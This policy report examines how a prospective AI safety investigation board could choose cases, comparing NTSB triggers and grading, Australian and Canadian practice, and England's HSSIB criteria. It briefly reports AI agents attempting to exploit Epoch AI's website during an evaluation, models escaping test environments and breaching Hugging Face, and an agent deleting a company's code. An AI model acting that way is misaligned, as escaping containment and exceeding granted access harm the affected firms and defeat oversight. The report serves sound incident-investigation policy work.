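# Criteria for deciding which AI failures a safety investigation board should examine

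## Why an investigation board has to choose its cases

A safety investigation board is a public body that finds out why an accident happened and recommends how to prevent the next one. It does not decide who was at fault or issue fines. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. In January 2026 the NTSB met in public to finish its inquiry into the collision of a regional jet and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, its chair, Homendy (2026), said the members were there to consider the proposed findings, the probable cause and the safety recommendations, which are what a board produces.

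The United States has no safety investigation board for artificial intelligence, though several groups have proposed one. Any AI board would receive far more reports than it could investigate. It would therefore need a trigger, meaning a condition that requires or permits it to open an investigation, and the choice of trigger would determine which failures the board could learn from.

Regulators, courts and incident databases also deal with AI failures. A regulator writes and enforces rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the US, can order a recall, while the NTSB can only recommend one. A court decides guilt or liability in the cases people bring to it. An incident database collects accounts of what went wrong. One of the most prominent, the AI Incident Database, relies on the public to submit reports, mostly press articles, and its editors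 cannot make a company hand over its logs.

The usual argument against giving all of this to one body is that people would stop talking to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals lead to conflicting design choices. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, sees the same problem with courts. Companies know the most about their own failures, but *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could use a frank written account of a harm against them.

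### Four terms

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. If the company using it (the deployer) lets it delete files on live servers without asking anyone, that permission is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet led to any event.

Suppose an AI agent issues a command to delete a company's code, and a lock on the server happens to block it. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a working safeguard. Wei and Heim mention a roughly similar real case, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

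This report counts both the blocked command and the lost code as incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Wei and Heim use the word in much the same way. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, define an AI incident more narrowly, as an event in which someone experienced tangible or intangible harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The blocked command is not an incident under their definition.

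Now suppose the agent's developer shipped it to every customer with permission to delete as a default setting. The failure is then systemic, meaning that its cause is shared and so it is likely to recur elsewhere. The size of the loss doesn't show whether a failure is systemic, because a blocked command at one small firm can have a systemic cause and a ruinous loss can come from one administrator's odd configuration.

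### From event to investigation

Between an event and an investigation there are three steps, and policy debates often run them together.

The first step is notification, in which someone tells the board that an event has occurred. The notifier may be a developer with a legal duty to report, a deployer acting voluntarily, or a member of the public. The board is not obliged to act on a notification.

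Next, staff triage the report. They check whether the event falls within the board's remit, establish a few basic facts, and compare those facts with the trigger. Much of this work is tedious sorting. In September 2023, by Dixon and Frase's figures, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five per incident. Staff triaging reports like these have to work out which ones describe the same incident before asking whether it matters.

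Only then does the board open an investigation, which means assigning people for months, demanding records, interviewing witnesses and publishing what it finds.

Most AI law so far concerns reporting incidents rather than investigating them. McGregor notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities. According to Wei and Heim, the recipient of a report may share the information, disclose it publicly, audit the company, or take regulatory action. The recipient could do all of these without investigating what caused the incident.

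It also makes sense to set a lower threshold for notifying the board than for opening an investigation, because a notification takes far fewer resources. If lawmakers use one word, such as "serious", for both thresholds, the board will never hear about smaller events that might have been worth investigating.

### How many events there are to choose from

By mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was Incident 1828, though the true total may differ slightly from that identification number. The pace of new entries has increased. Atherton (2026) reported 108 in *AI Incident Roundup* for the three months to the end of January 2026, and 148 in a later roundup for May to July. Going by the identification numbers, editors added about 575 entries between the start of November 2025 and the middle of November 2026.

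The entries are a mixed lot. Among the newest in November:

- An autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt.
- A Taiwanese romance-scam ring allegedly used voice-changing software to cheat more than 20,000 people out of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million.
- An altered video showed a Slovenian surgeon endorsing a supposed parasite remedy.
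- AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group, while another firm was running a safety evaluation.

Other counts give very different totals. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to gather events from news coverage. In November 2026 it listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them with no known harm in the real world. The pool therefore ranges from fewer than two thousand events to more than ten times as many, depending on whether the count includes hazards and what companies see internally.

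None of these is a fair sample of AI failures. MIT researchers who rate the severity of the database's entries warn, in the AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, that voluntary reporting brings some sampling bias. They add that rating incidents one by one misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. A future board that drew its cases from the public databases would start with a pool that leaned toward publicized failures, before it had applied any trigger.

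### Has anyone with legal powers looked at them?

Investigators have examined some AI incidents under compulsory powers (the legal power to demand documents, testimony and access). The NTSB has investigated crashes of cars that were fully or partly driving themselves, including one that killed a Tesla driver in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and one in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The highway safety regulator has also investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot; Dixon and Frase put the number of reported crashes at more than 736 by 2023. Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over the romance scam. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an official investigation after AI models escaped their test environments and attacked outside platforms.

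In these cases, prosecutors and regulators examined whether somebody had broken a rule, while the NTSB examined causes. The NTSB could do so because the events were road crashes, which it already had the authority to investigate. When a chatbot or coding agent fails, the sector it fails in has no investigator with similar authority.

No safety board with compulsory powers appears to have investigated a failure of a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a similar point in the Guardian in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In passages reprinted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined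 the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

### Two ways to choose wrongly

A board with limited staff has to choose its cases, because investigators working on a case that teaches nothing are unavailable for one that would teach a great deal. With unlimited staff, the board could open every case and miss none of the useful ones, though it would still investigate some that taught nothing.

A little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a board learns of *N* events a year, a fraction *p* of them have a systemic cause worth finding, and it has the staff for *K* investigations. If *d* of those turn out to be duds, it has examined *K* − *d* of the useful cases, and the number it has missed is

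*M* = *pN* − (*K* − *d*).

To use invented but plausible numbers, a board might face 600 events, a tenth of them systemic, and be able to investigate 20. Even with perfect selection (*d* = 0), it would miss 40 of the 60 useful cases, and each dud would add one more missed case. If it chose at random, it could expect about 18 duds and would miss about 58 useful cases.

If a board loosens its trigger for investigations, it will miss fewer useful cases, but more events will qualify than its staff can investigate. It must then either choose among them by a second rule or investigate each one badly. A tighter trigger keeps the caseload manageable but rules out in advance any case it doesn't describe.

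The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts events and a board is trying to find causes. If the 60 useful events come from 15 shared causes, 20 investigations are enough to cover every cause, provided no more than five go to events that aren't useful or to causes the board has already examined. Which cases a board picks can therefore matter more than how many it investigates.

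Whether a case is worth opening depends on its cause, but nobody knows the cause until the investigation is over. Triage staff have only the notification, which describes what happened, who was affected, how bad it was, and which system was involved. Every trigger for opening a case is therefore a guess about the cause based on such facts.

An unproductive investigation is also easier to notice than a missed case, because it costs money and produces a thin report. A missed case comes to light only if the same failure happens again somewhere and someone makes the connection. A board that worries about its reputation will therefore tend to guard against unproductive investigations by choosing events that everyone has already heard of, which look safest.

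### What the proposals would investigate

In a proposal for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase call for an independent board to find the root cause whenever "a significant AI incident" occurs. A footnote leaves the definition of "significant" to a future classification of AI harms. Dixon and Frase also expect the board to keep companies accountable, which is hard to reconcile with Wei and Heim's finding and could affect the choice of cases. An agency looking for accountability wants a culprit, while one looking for lessons may prefer a failure in which everybody followed the rules.

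In March 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, published a framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI products under supervision and with some exemptions from the rules. Its author, Michelle Sipics, modelled it on aviation and health care and put identifying root causes ahead of enforcement. Companies in Utah's testing programme would pledge to publish the findings. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, the framework covers "GenAI incidents", cases in which AI systems cause direct harm through their development, deployment or outputs. This definition sets no minimum severity, so trivial harm would seem to qualify, but its requirement of direct harm on its face excludes near misses.

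Arnold and Llerena want a federal body to investigate "serious AI incidents", with the power to compel documents and testimony. They also write that investigations should open "only upon clear triggers". That is a sensible demand, but "serious" does not meet it. Their one worked example is the Hugging Face breach, which they call serious and costly though less severe than a plane crash. So the word does not require deaths. How much cost it requires is anyone's guess. (A bill of November 2026 would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents.)

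Among the November entries, the romance scam looks serious and significant, with 20,000 victims and US$28 million lost, but the average loss was roughly US$1,400. A board would have to decide whether to judge harm by the total or by the worst-off victim. The MIT tracker rates harm in 13 categories at five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, so a board using "serious" as a criterion would have to draw a line in every category. It would also have to decide whether harm that nearly happened counts, which determines whether it could examine the agents that tried to exploit Epoch AI's website.

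The Toyooka bus is the harder case. It scraped a wall and hurt nobody, so it is neither serious nor significant in the ordinary sense, and Aspen's framework would exclude it because a bus's driving software is not generative AI. But if the bus hit the wall because of how its software weighs an oncoming vehicle against a roadside obstacle, every vehicle with that software may do the same, and one could hit a pedestrian instead of a wall. The city had not established the cause when it suspended the service. The scam harmed people, but a board might learn less from investigating it, mainly that criminals use voice changers.

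Arnold and Llerena add the condition that an investigation should "be bound to the incident". They mean this to protect developers, and it would stop a board from using one event as a pretext to go through a company's files. Read strictly, it would also stop investigators in a case like Toyooka's from looking beyond the one bus, when the useful question is how many other buses run the same software.

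## How transport accident boards choose

The NTSB's statute sets a separate rule for each kind of transport. If the Toyooka bus had hit its wall in Ohio, the NTSB could have investigated but would not have been required to. If a four-seat plane had broken a wing against the same wall while taxiing to take off, the NTSB would have had to investigate, even if no one aboard was hurt.

### What the law obliges the board to investigate

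Sections 1131 and 1132 of Title 49, the part of the U.S. Code that covers transportation, list the accidents the NTSB must or may investigate. Most of the rules depend on facts that someone could establish within days, such as the type of vehicle and whether anyone died.

| Kind of transport | What opens a case |
|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Every accident |
| Highway | Any accident the board selects |
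| Railroad | A death, substantial property damage, or a passenger train (with exceptions for level crossings and trespassers) |
| Pipeline | A death, substantial property damage or significant harm to the environment |
| Marine | A "major marine casualty", under rules the board shares with the Coast Guard |
| Any other transport accident | The board decides that it is catastrophic, that it involves recurring problems, or that investigating it would carry out the statute |

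The highway rule contains no criteria, so the board can decide whether to investigate a crash regardless of how many people it killed.

The last row is a catch-all for accidents that lawmakers did not anticipate. Its second ground, recurring problems, is the only ground in the list based on a pattern across accidents. Its third ground is nearly circular, since it lets the board investigate whenever doing so is part of its job.

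The board has kept the clause vague on purpose. When the board revised its rules, the American Trucking Associations asked it to define "catastrophic". The board declined in NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), saying that the meaning varies with the type of transport and the circumstances, and that the statute leaves the decision to the board. That is reasonable for a clause meant to cover unforeseen cases, but it means that nobody outside the board can point to a case it should have opened and didn't.

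Mandatory triggers have a different problem, because Congress can require investigations without paying for the staff to do them. The railroad rule covered any accident involving a passenger train until 2024, when Congress let the board skip level-crossing collisions and accidents to trespassers unless they kill or seriously injure people aboard a passenger train. The board still seems to have too few staff for the investigations it must do. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* has a twenty-page appendix on accident investigations not completed, which lists required pipeline and railroad cases. The longest list, at about twelve pages, covers freight-train accidents that killed nobody but did damage above a reporting limit. Damage is a convenient trigger because it is easy to measure, but it evidently brings in many accidents that the board would rather not spend time on.

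### What counts as an aircraft accident

A duty to investigate every aviation accident is workable only if everybody knows what an accident is. The definition is in section 830.2 of the federal transport regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*. An aircraft accident is an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft that meets two conditions:

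- It happens between the moment anyone boards intending to fly and the moment everyone who boarded has got off.
- Somebody dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft receives substantial damage.

The regulation then defines "serious" injury and "substantial" damage clearly enough that a duty officer could apply most of the criteria over the phone. An injury is serious if it requires a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days of the injury. A broken bone is also serious, unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. Damage is substantial if it affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally need major repair. Dented skin, burst tyres and the failure of a single engine do not count.

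The definition does not depend on cause. In August 2023 a Delta Air Lines flight descending into Atlanta hit turbulence that seriously injured two passengers and two flight attendants. Nothing had gone wrong with the plane, but the injuries alone made the event an accident. The board later found that the crew had flown into fast-building clouds that did not show up as a turbulence risk on their weather radar.

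In aviation law, an "incident" is an occurrence other than an accident that affects or could affect safety. The word has a broader meaning in debates about AI. The board can choose whether to investigate incidents, but operators must notify it immediately of certain serious ones.

The classification matters enough that the U.S. Code lets an aircraft's owner or operator appeal a finding that an occurrence was an accident, unless somebody died. The criteria also need updating as technology changes. The NTSB once used a weight threshold for drones, but its *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) removed it because the board had concluded that weight was no longer an appropriate criterion. Damage to a drone now makes an occurrence an accident only if the drone holds an airworthiness certificate, though a death or serious injury does so for any drone.

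### Every crash gets a file, but few get a team

The duty in section 1131 is to "investigate or have investigated (in detail the Board prescribes)". The words in brackets let the board decide how much work to do on each case. In aviation, this is most of the choice it has, because it must open a case on every accident.

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Classification* sets out four levels:

- **Class 1** is for very significant accidents, generally involving large aircraft and commercial flights. A large team usually spends considerable time at the scene.
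- **Class 2** also uses a large team. It may involve very complex systems, several organisations, or poor control of risk by the operator, manufacturer, maintainer and regulator.
- **Class 3** has one lead investigator, with specialists if needed, and looks for safety issues underlying the accident.
- **Class 4** has one investigator, who generally works remotely, examines only what bears directly on the accident, and reports within six months.

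The NTSB says it grades its investigations because many accidents have similar causes, and a detailed investigation may turn up nothing new. Staff make an initial classification from the available facts and can change it if safety issues emerge, which lets the board reconsider if its first guess about the cause was wrong.

The board does not appear to publish counts for the four classes, but figures for an earlier set of categories give a fair idea of them. *Aviation Accident Investigation Costs*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, uses those categories to break down completed NTSB investigations of events in fiscal years 2015 to 2021. General aviation here means flying other than by airlines and charter operators.

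| Type of NTSB investigation | Cases | Average cost (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 24 | $1,339,801 |
| General aviation, investigators went to the scene | 1,057 | $47,264 |
| General aviation, investigators did not go to the scene | 2,146 | $11,792 |
| Data collection, mainly from the pilot | 3,718 | $3,333 |
| Incidents with a public report | 96 | $100,856 |

On average, one major investigation cost as much as about 400 data-collection cases, the cheapest type. The 24 major investigations cost around $32 million in total, while the 3,718 data-collection cases cost $12 million.

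The incident row stands out because the NTSB spent twice as much on the average incident as on the average general aviation crash that drew investigators to the scene, although most of those crashes were fatal. It could spend that much because it chose which incidents to investigate. The FAA recorded roughly 1,100 incidents a year in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, while the 96 that the NTSB investigated average about 14 a year. If the two periods are comparable, the NTSB investigated fewer than one in seventy. According to the FAA, the NTSB focuses on incidents with greater safety impacts, including those that involve new technology.

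More recent figures also show that few reports go beyond probable cause. In the year to September 2025, the NTSB opened 1,185 domestic aviation investigations, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). That year its aviation office issued 1,182 reports that only determined a probable cause and six that identified wider safety issues. Those six led to 44 safety recommendations.

Of those 44 recommendations, 31 came from three events in which nobody died or suffered a serious injury:

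- A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon, which led to 19 recommendations.
- A FedEx cargo plane landed without its wheels in Tennessee, and the crew struggled to open a door and deploy an evacuation slide. The board later traced the trouble to a faulty latch and made seven recommendations.
- Smoke filled a Southwest Airlines cockpit after a bird strike in Louisiana, which led to five.

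In the same year, the board finished its reports on a medical flight crash that killed five people in Nevada and a helicopter crash that killed six in California, and made no recommendations in either. Recommendations are only a rough measure of what an investigation teaches, and the board had chosen to examine the three harmless events closely because they looked instructive. But a rule that ranked cases by deaths would have put all three below the Nevada and California crashes.

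Brief reports are useful too. In September 2025 the board issued recommendations about cracking in the landing gear of two old Cessna models, after reviewing several investigations it had already closed. Earlier that year it compared several crashes of Van's light aircraft and warned pilots that exceeding the speed limit can shake the airframe apart. The board could see these patterns because it had many brief reports written in roughly the same way, and a single crash would not have shown either one.

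Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, an investigation by student journalists at Indiana University, found that the board left the on-scene work to the FAA or others in about one in five fatal crashes. It also found, from board documents, that the board considers media coverage and celebrity when deciding where to send people. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that after years of trying, the board still could not use its own data on staff time to guide decisions about resources. Without such data, the board would have trouble showing that a detailed investigation isn't worth the money.

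### Choosing among highway crashes

The board is not required to investigate every road crash, and it has too few investigators to do so. Rob Molloy, then head of its highway office, told a conference that an average of 104 people a day died on US roads in 2020. Green Fleet Magazine reported that he had 30 people to investigate crashes and used a ranking system to choose which ones to examine.

According to the budget request, the office looks for crashes with safety implications for the whole country. These may expose a national problem, kill many people, or attract high interest because of the circumstances or an emerging technology such as automated driving. Molloy told Heavy Duty Trucking that the board usually chooses a crash that is big enough to draw national interest and has a safety issue to examine, or one that concerns something the board has not looked at for a while. Sometimes,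 he said, the board sees a crash that would show the benefits of an improvement already on its "most wanted" list.

That last reason is somewhat suspect. A board that investigates a crash to illustrate a recommendation it has already made is campaigning, and it will learn less than it would from crashes it didn't understand. The campaigning may save lives, since a recommendation has no effect if everyone ignores it, but it takes up investigators who could be working on those other crashes.

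Even so, the highway office produces many recommendations from few cases. In the year to September 2025, the NTSB issued eight highway reports, four of which made a total of 32 new recommendations. Only about one in 200 aviation reports led to new recommendations, though that comparison favors the highway office because most aviation cases cost so little. The budget per recommendation was about $340,000 for the highway office and $900,000 for the aviation office, which also has to help with foreign crashes. These figures suggest that letting an office choose its cases is no more wasteful than requiring it to investigate every accident.

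The highway office can say little about the crashes it doesn't investigate. It has no equivalent of the 1,182 thin aviation reports, and has to look for trends in its own few investigations and in research and data.

### The international rule, Australia and Canada

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to open an investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, are entitled to send representatives. In the year to September 2025, the NTSB was notified of 1,086 foreign investigations and assigned representatives to 455 of them.

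The number of airliner accidents that the rule has to cover is small. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 101 worldwide in 2025, down from 140 the year before. Yet a duty to open an investigation does not guarantee a published report. Countries had released final reports on only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and 41% of the fatal ones, according to figures from the foundation reported by AIN (2026), an aviation news service. Some of the missing reports may only be late. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months, and complicated cases take longer.

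Australia and Canada rely more on discretion. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau may investigate any transport safety matter within its remit. It assigns its limited staff to the cases it expects to benefit safety most, giving priority to risks to passengers. It classifies investigations as short, defined, systemic or major. A short investigation is largely desk work on a common kind of event, while a systemic one usually covers several organisations.

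Canada's Transportation Safety Board has six classes, and it also asks whether an investigation is likely to reduce risk. At its lowest domestic level, class 5, it gathers data on an occurrence and keeps it for later analysis. Its class 1 is a "safety issue investigation", which examines several occurrences that together point to an unsafe condition, whereas the United States uses class 1 for a very significant accident. A board that wanted to find systemic failures could reasonably copy the Canadian version, because it includes patterns of small events in the formal procedure. The US board also investigates such patterns, as it did with the Cessna landing gear, but outside its four classes.

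### Three events under the American rules

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a private pilot flying alone loses control of a small plane on approach to a country airfield and dies. Because the pilot died, the crash counts as an accident under section 830.2, so section 1132 requires the NTSB to investigate. Staff check the facts and find nothing unfamiliar. One investigator takes the case, perhaps at class 3 or 4, and probably visits the wreck. The report gives a probable cause and makes no recommendations. Investigators can consult the file if the same model of plane crashes in the same way the next year.

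On February 25, 2025, a Boeing 737 and a business jet came into conflict on a runway in Chicago. Because nobody died and the aircraft did not collide, the event was an incident, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had no duty to investigate. The NTSB investigated anyway, and lists the event among its ongoing significant cases, alongside the Potomac collision that killed 67 people. Of the 20 aviation cases on that list, ten involved no deaths. One concerns corrosion found on two firefighting aircraft, which is closer to a hazard than to an event. The NTSB probably takes a runway case this seriously because it may expose a weakness in air traffic control or airport procedures that also affects other flights, whereas a lone pilot's mistake usually doesn't.

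The third event was a crash in Wisconsin in May 2023, when a 17-year-old driver who was texting swerved past a stopped school bus and killed a 13-year-old waiting to board it. Section 1131 did not require the board to investigate, and the board does not investigate nearly all of the hundred or so road deaths on an average day. It chose to investigate this one, made a new recommendation to the car safety regulator, repeated an old one to phone manufacturers, and used the case in a national alert about phones and driving. The board would very likely not have opened even a thin file if a texting driver had killed an adult on an empty road the same morning.

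The law requires an investigation of the pilot's death. The Chicago close call gets a larger one because the board expects to learn from it, and the Wisconsin crash gets one because the board chose it from tens of thousands.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The most useful practice for an AI board to borrow is deciding separately whether to open a file and how deeply to investigate. This makes the decision to open a file less consequential. If a low-level file costs a few thousand dollars, the board can open many that prove unnecessary, and it can upgrade a case if more evidence emerges. A residual clause that mentions recurring problems would also be worth copying, since nobody drafting an AI statute now will foresee every kind of failure.

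Whether an AI board could afford to open a file on every incident depends on which count of incidents is used. The AI Incident Database added about 575 entries in a year, half the number of aviation cases the NTSB opens. At $3,333 each, the cost of a data-collection case, those files would cost about $2 million. But Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents inside companies, and 20,000 files at that price would cost $67 million, nearly half of the NTSB's $145 million budget. The actual cost could be higher. A small-plane file is cheap because investigators have seen most of what it covers before. The NTSB can set a case aside as familiar only because it has looked into about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States. A new AI board would have no such experience, and in its early years it could easily mistake a new failure for a routine one.

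The aviation definition of an accident is hard to apply to AI. An aviation accident happens between boarding and getting off, and a doctor or mechanic can confirm the harm. It is much harder to say when an incident with a chatbot begins, or whether months of conversation caused the harm a person suffered. If the definition requires the AI system to have caused or contributed to the harm, a board has to answer the main question of an investigation before it can open one. The turbulence over Atlanta, by contrast, qualified as an accident before anyone knew why it had happened. If an AI board followed aviation and accepted any serious harm that occurs during the use of an AI system, many of those harms would have nothing to do with the software, because people use chatbots for nearly everything.

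An AI board would also know less than the NTSB about who operates the systems it investigates. When a plane crashes, the operator must tell the NTSB at once, give the aircraft's registration and the names of its owner and operator, and preserve the wreckage and records. AI has no comparable register of deployers. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may not know who is running it, and neither would a board. That makes it hard to find other users of a faulty system, and nobody can work out a failure rate without knowing how much the system has been used.

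The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to give priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds that an accident may have been an intentional criminal act. The board can still carry on its own investigation. A board whose notifications included romance scams and faked medical videos would face this situation constantly, whereas it seldom arises with plane crashes.

The NTSB's highway office is probably a better model than its aviation office for how an AI board should choose cases. It faces far more events than it can examine, works alongside state investigators, and looks for the few crashes with national implications. An AI board that copied it would need to add the low-effort case files that the highway office lacks. It would also need to be careful about using "high interest" as a reason for opening a case, since that favours publicized failures.

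## How England's health investigators choose

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in the National Health Service (NHS) and in private health care. Like the NTSB, it does not assign blame. The NTSB's highway office picks a few crashes from tens of thousands. HSSIB has far more events to choose from, so it chooses a type of problem to investigate and uses particular events as examples.

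The NHS collects reports of more than 2 million patient safety events a year (Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues, *Closing investigations*, 2025). NHS England's chair, Penny Dash, told the Health and Social Care Committee that local teams carry out around 3,000 investigations a year (*The work of NHS England*, 2026). HSSIB, which has about 50 staff, launched 16 investigations in the year to March 2026 (HSSIB, 2026), or about one for every 125,000 reported events.

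The Department of Health's *Report of the Expert Advisory Group* (2016), which set out the design of the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), said HSIB would be selective and leave the great majority of investigations to others. It also said the health service lacked the capacity to investigate common causes that recur in different settings. HSIB began work in April 2017, and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced it in October 2023.

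In July 2026, MPs were considering a bill that would abolish HSSIB and move its functions to the Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*.

### The four criteria

According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, HSSIB reviewed its selection criteria after it opened. It now grades a possible subject as minor, moderate or major on each of four criteria.

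| Criterion | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential harm to patients and staff | Low risk of harm, such as a minor reversible condition or a slight loss of quality of life | Risk of temporary disability, a reversible condition or a moderate loss of quality of life | Serious risk to life, health or wellbeing, including death and permanent disability |
| Scale of the issue | A limited range of settings, such as a single hospital | A moderate range, such as several settings in one region | A wide range of settings across the country |
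| Health inequalities | No obvious link to significant inequalities | A possible link | A strong link |
| Potential to drive improvement | An investigation would be unlikely to teach anything new or help improve safety | It may add to existing knowledge and support work already under way | It would probably teach something new and help improve safety |

The harm grades also cover infringements of a person's rights or welfare, from minor to significant. The published table has no weights or pass mark, so two people could agree on every grade and still disagree about whether to investigate.

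Harm can be actual or potential, so a hazard can receive a major grade before anyone gets hurt. The NTSB's mandatory triggers don't work this way.

The last criterion is the most unusual because it concerns the investigation rather than the failure. A fatal and widespread problem would score badly on it if everyone already knew the causes and another report would change nothing. Staff still have to guess what they will learn, but at least they have to do so openly.

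### What changed from HSIB

HSIB planned to investigate up to 30 cases a year. It considered each case's impact, the systemic risk and the potential for learning, according to MDU Journal, which is published by an organisation that gives doctors legal advice. HSIB's founding directions also mentioned new forms of harm, which the current four criteria do not list separately.

HSSIB's criteria add health inequalities and replace learning with improvement. The second change may matter more, because people can learn from a report without acting on it. Jeremy Hunt, who set up HSIB when he was health secretary, told the Health and Social Care Committee that often very little happens after a recommendation because hospitals are busy. HSSIB also makes fewer recommendations than HSIB did. Its 16 reports in the year to March 2026 contained 20, whereas HSIB's first 22 national investigations produced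 85.

Replacing systemic risk with scale can underrate a problem that has not yet spread. HSSIB describes scale as how widespread and systemic an issue is, but grades it by the range of settings where the issue occurs. If one hospital found a dangerous fault in a new infusion pump that every other hospital was about to buy, the cause would be systemic, but the scale, read literally, would be minor. An AI board that copied the wording would have the same difficulty with a newly released model that had so far failed at only one company.

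### Choosing an issue instead of an event

Staff at one NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) were trying to resuscitate a patient when they noticed that the bag attached to an oxygen cylinder was not inflating between breaths. The trust asked HSIB to look into portable oxygen systems. HSIB found that the systems in use across the NHS did not show clearly whether oxygen was reaching the patient, and it made recommendations about their design and regulation. HSIB called the resuscitation a "reference event", an incident that served as an example of a wider problem.

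For *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?* (2024), Crompton, Waring and colleagues interviewed 19 HSIB staff and 14 outsiders between 2019 and 2021. One co-author, Rosie Benneyworth, now runs HSSIB. Investigators had difficulty finding good examples and doubted whether the chosen events necessarily represented a common problem. One wanted a better reason for picking an event than that it was "particularly interesting or serious". Some said they worked out the wider risks from hunches, and others worried that they were repeating an investigation the hospital had already done.

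HSIB responded by giving its data analysts a larger role in checking whether an event was significant. It also set up a panel of clinical and safety specialists to define the purpose of each investigation. The panel discussed recent referrals and areas where HSIB thought it should be working, even if no one had referred a case. According to Crompton and colleagues, HSIB later began moving away from reference events and towards choosing the most significant concerns from several sources of information.

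Investigating an issue rather than an event has some practical advantages. Investigators can collect examples from several hospitals, including ones where a safeguard worked. They can also start without first establishing that a particular failure caused a particular death. Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB investigates safety risks, not poor performance, and that good organisations have safety risks too. When HSSIB launches an investigation, she said, many organisations ask its staff to visit. They would probably be less welcoming if the investigation were about the death of one of their patients.

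But a board that chooses issues can easily choose ones that are too broad. Investigators could work for years on "poor communication in hospitals" because, unlike a plane crash, it has no wreck to examine and no single time when things went wrong. Incidents are still useful for giving investigators something specific to explain, even when they are no longer the reason for opening a case.

For the coding agents described earlier, an AI board that worked like the NTSB's aviation office would investigate one company's deleted code. A board that worked like HSSIB would investigate coding agents that have permission to delete files on live servers, with the deleted code as one example and a command blocked by a lock as another. It could question developers about default settings and ask deployers why they accepted them. To learn how common the problem was, it would need reports from many companies,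 and no AI body has anything close to the NHS's 2 million reports a year.

### Grading two investigations

HSSIB recently investigated whether temporary NHS staff feel able to raise safety concerns. Benneyworth told the committee that the investigation found significant levels of racism and discrimination, which made it harder for these staff to speak up. The National Guardian's Office, which promotes speaking up in the health service, acted on HSSIB's recommendation.

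HSIB had earlier investigated acute aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the artery that carries blood from the heart. It is a rare cause of chest pain and its symptoms vary, so staff in non-specialist hospitals may not recognise it.

The grades below are estimates based on the published criteria, and HSSIB might grade the cases differently. The aortic case also predates the criteria.

| Criterion | Temporary staff | Aortic dissection |
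|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | Moderate or major: an unreported danger could kill a patient, but the link is indirect | Major: a missed diagnosis can be fatal |
| Scale | Major: temporary staff work throughout the NHS | Major: a patient could arrive at any emergency department |
| Health inequalities | Moderate: discrimination against staff may also affect some groups of patients | Minor: no obvious link |
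| Potential to drive improvement | Major: a national body could act on the findings | Major: better recognition could get patients treated sooner |

Both investigations could begin without a spectacular event. The problem with temporary staff is a standing condition, meaning that it continues without any single event that began it, so a board that waited for an accident might never examine it. Aortic dissection kills people, but staff at any one non-specialist hospital see few cases and could easily mistake a missed diagnosis for bad luck.

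The aortic dissection work also has a measurable result. HSSIB says that improvements in diagnosis are helping more than 300 additional patients a year get life-saving treatment. The figure is HSSIB's own, and other people also worked on those improvements, but few safety investigators can quantify their results.

The improvement grades are the least reliable part of this exercise because it is easy to give a grade of "major" once a recommendation has worked. The staff who chose these subjects did not yet know whether the recommendations would work.

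### Risks that no single organisation can fix

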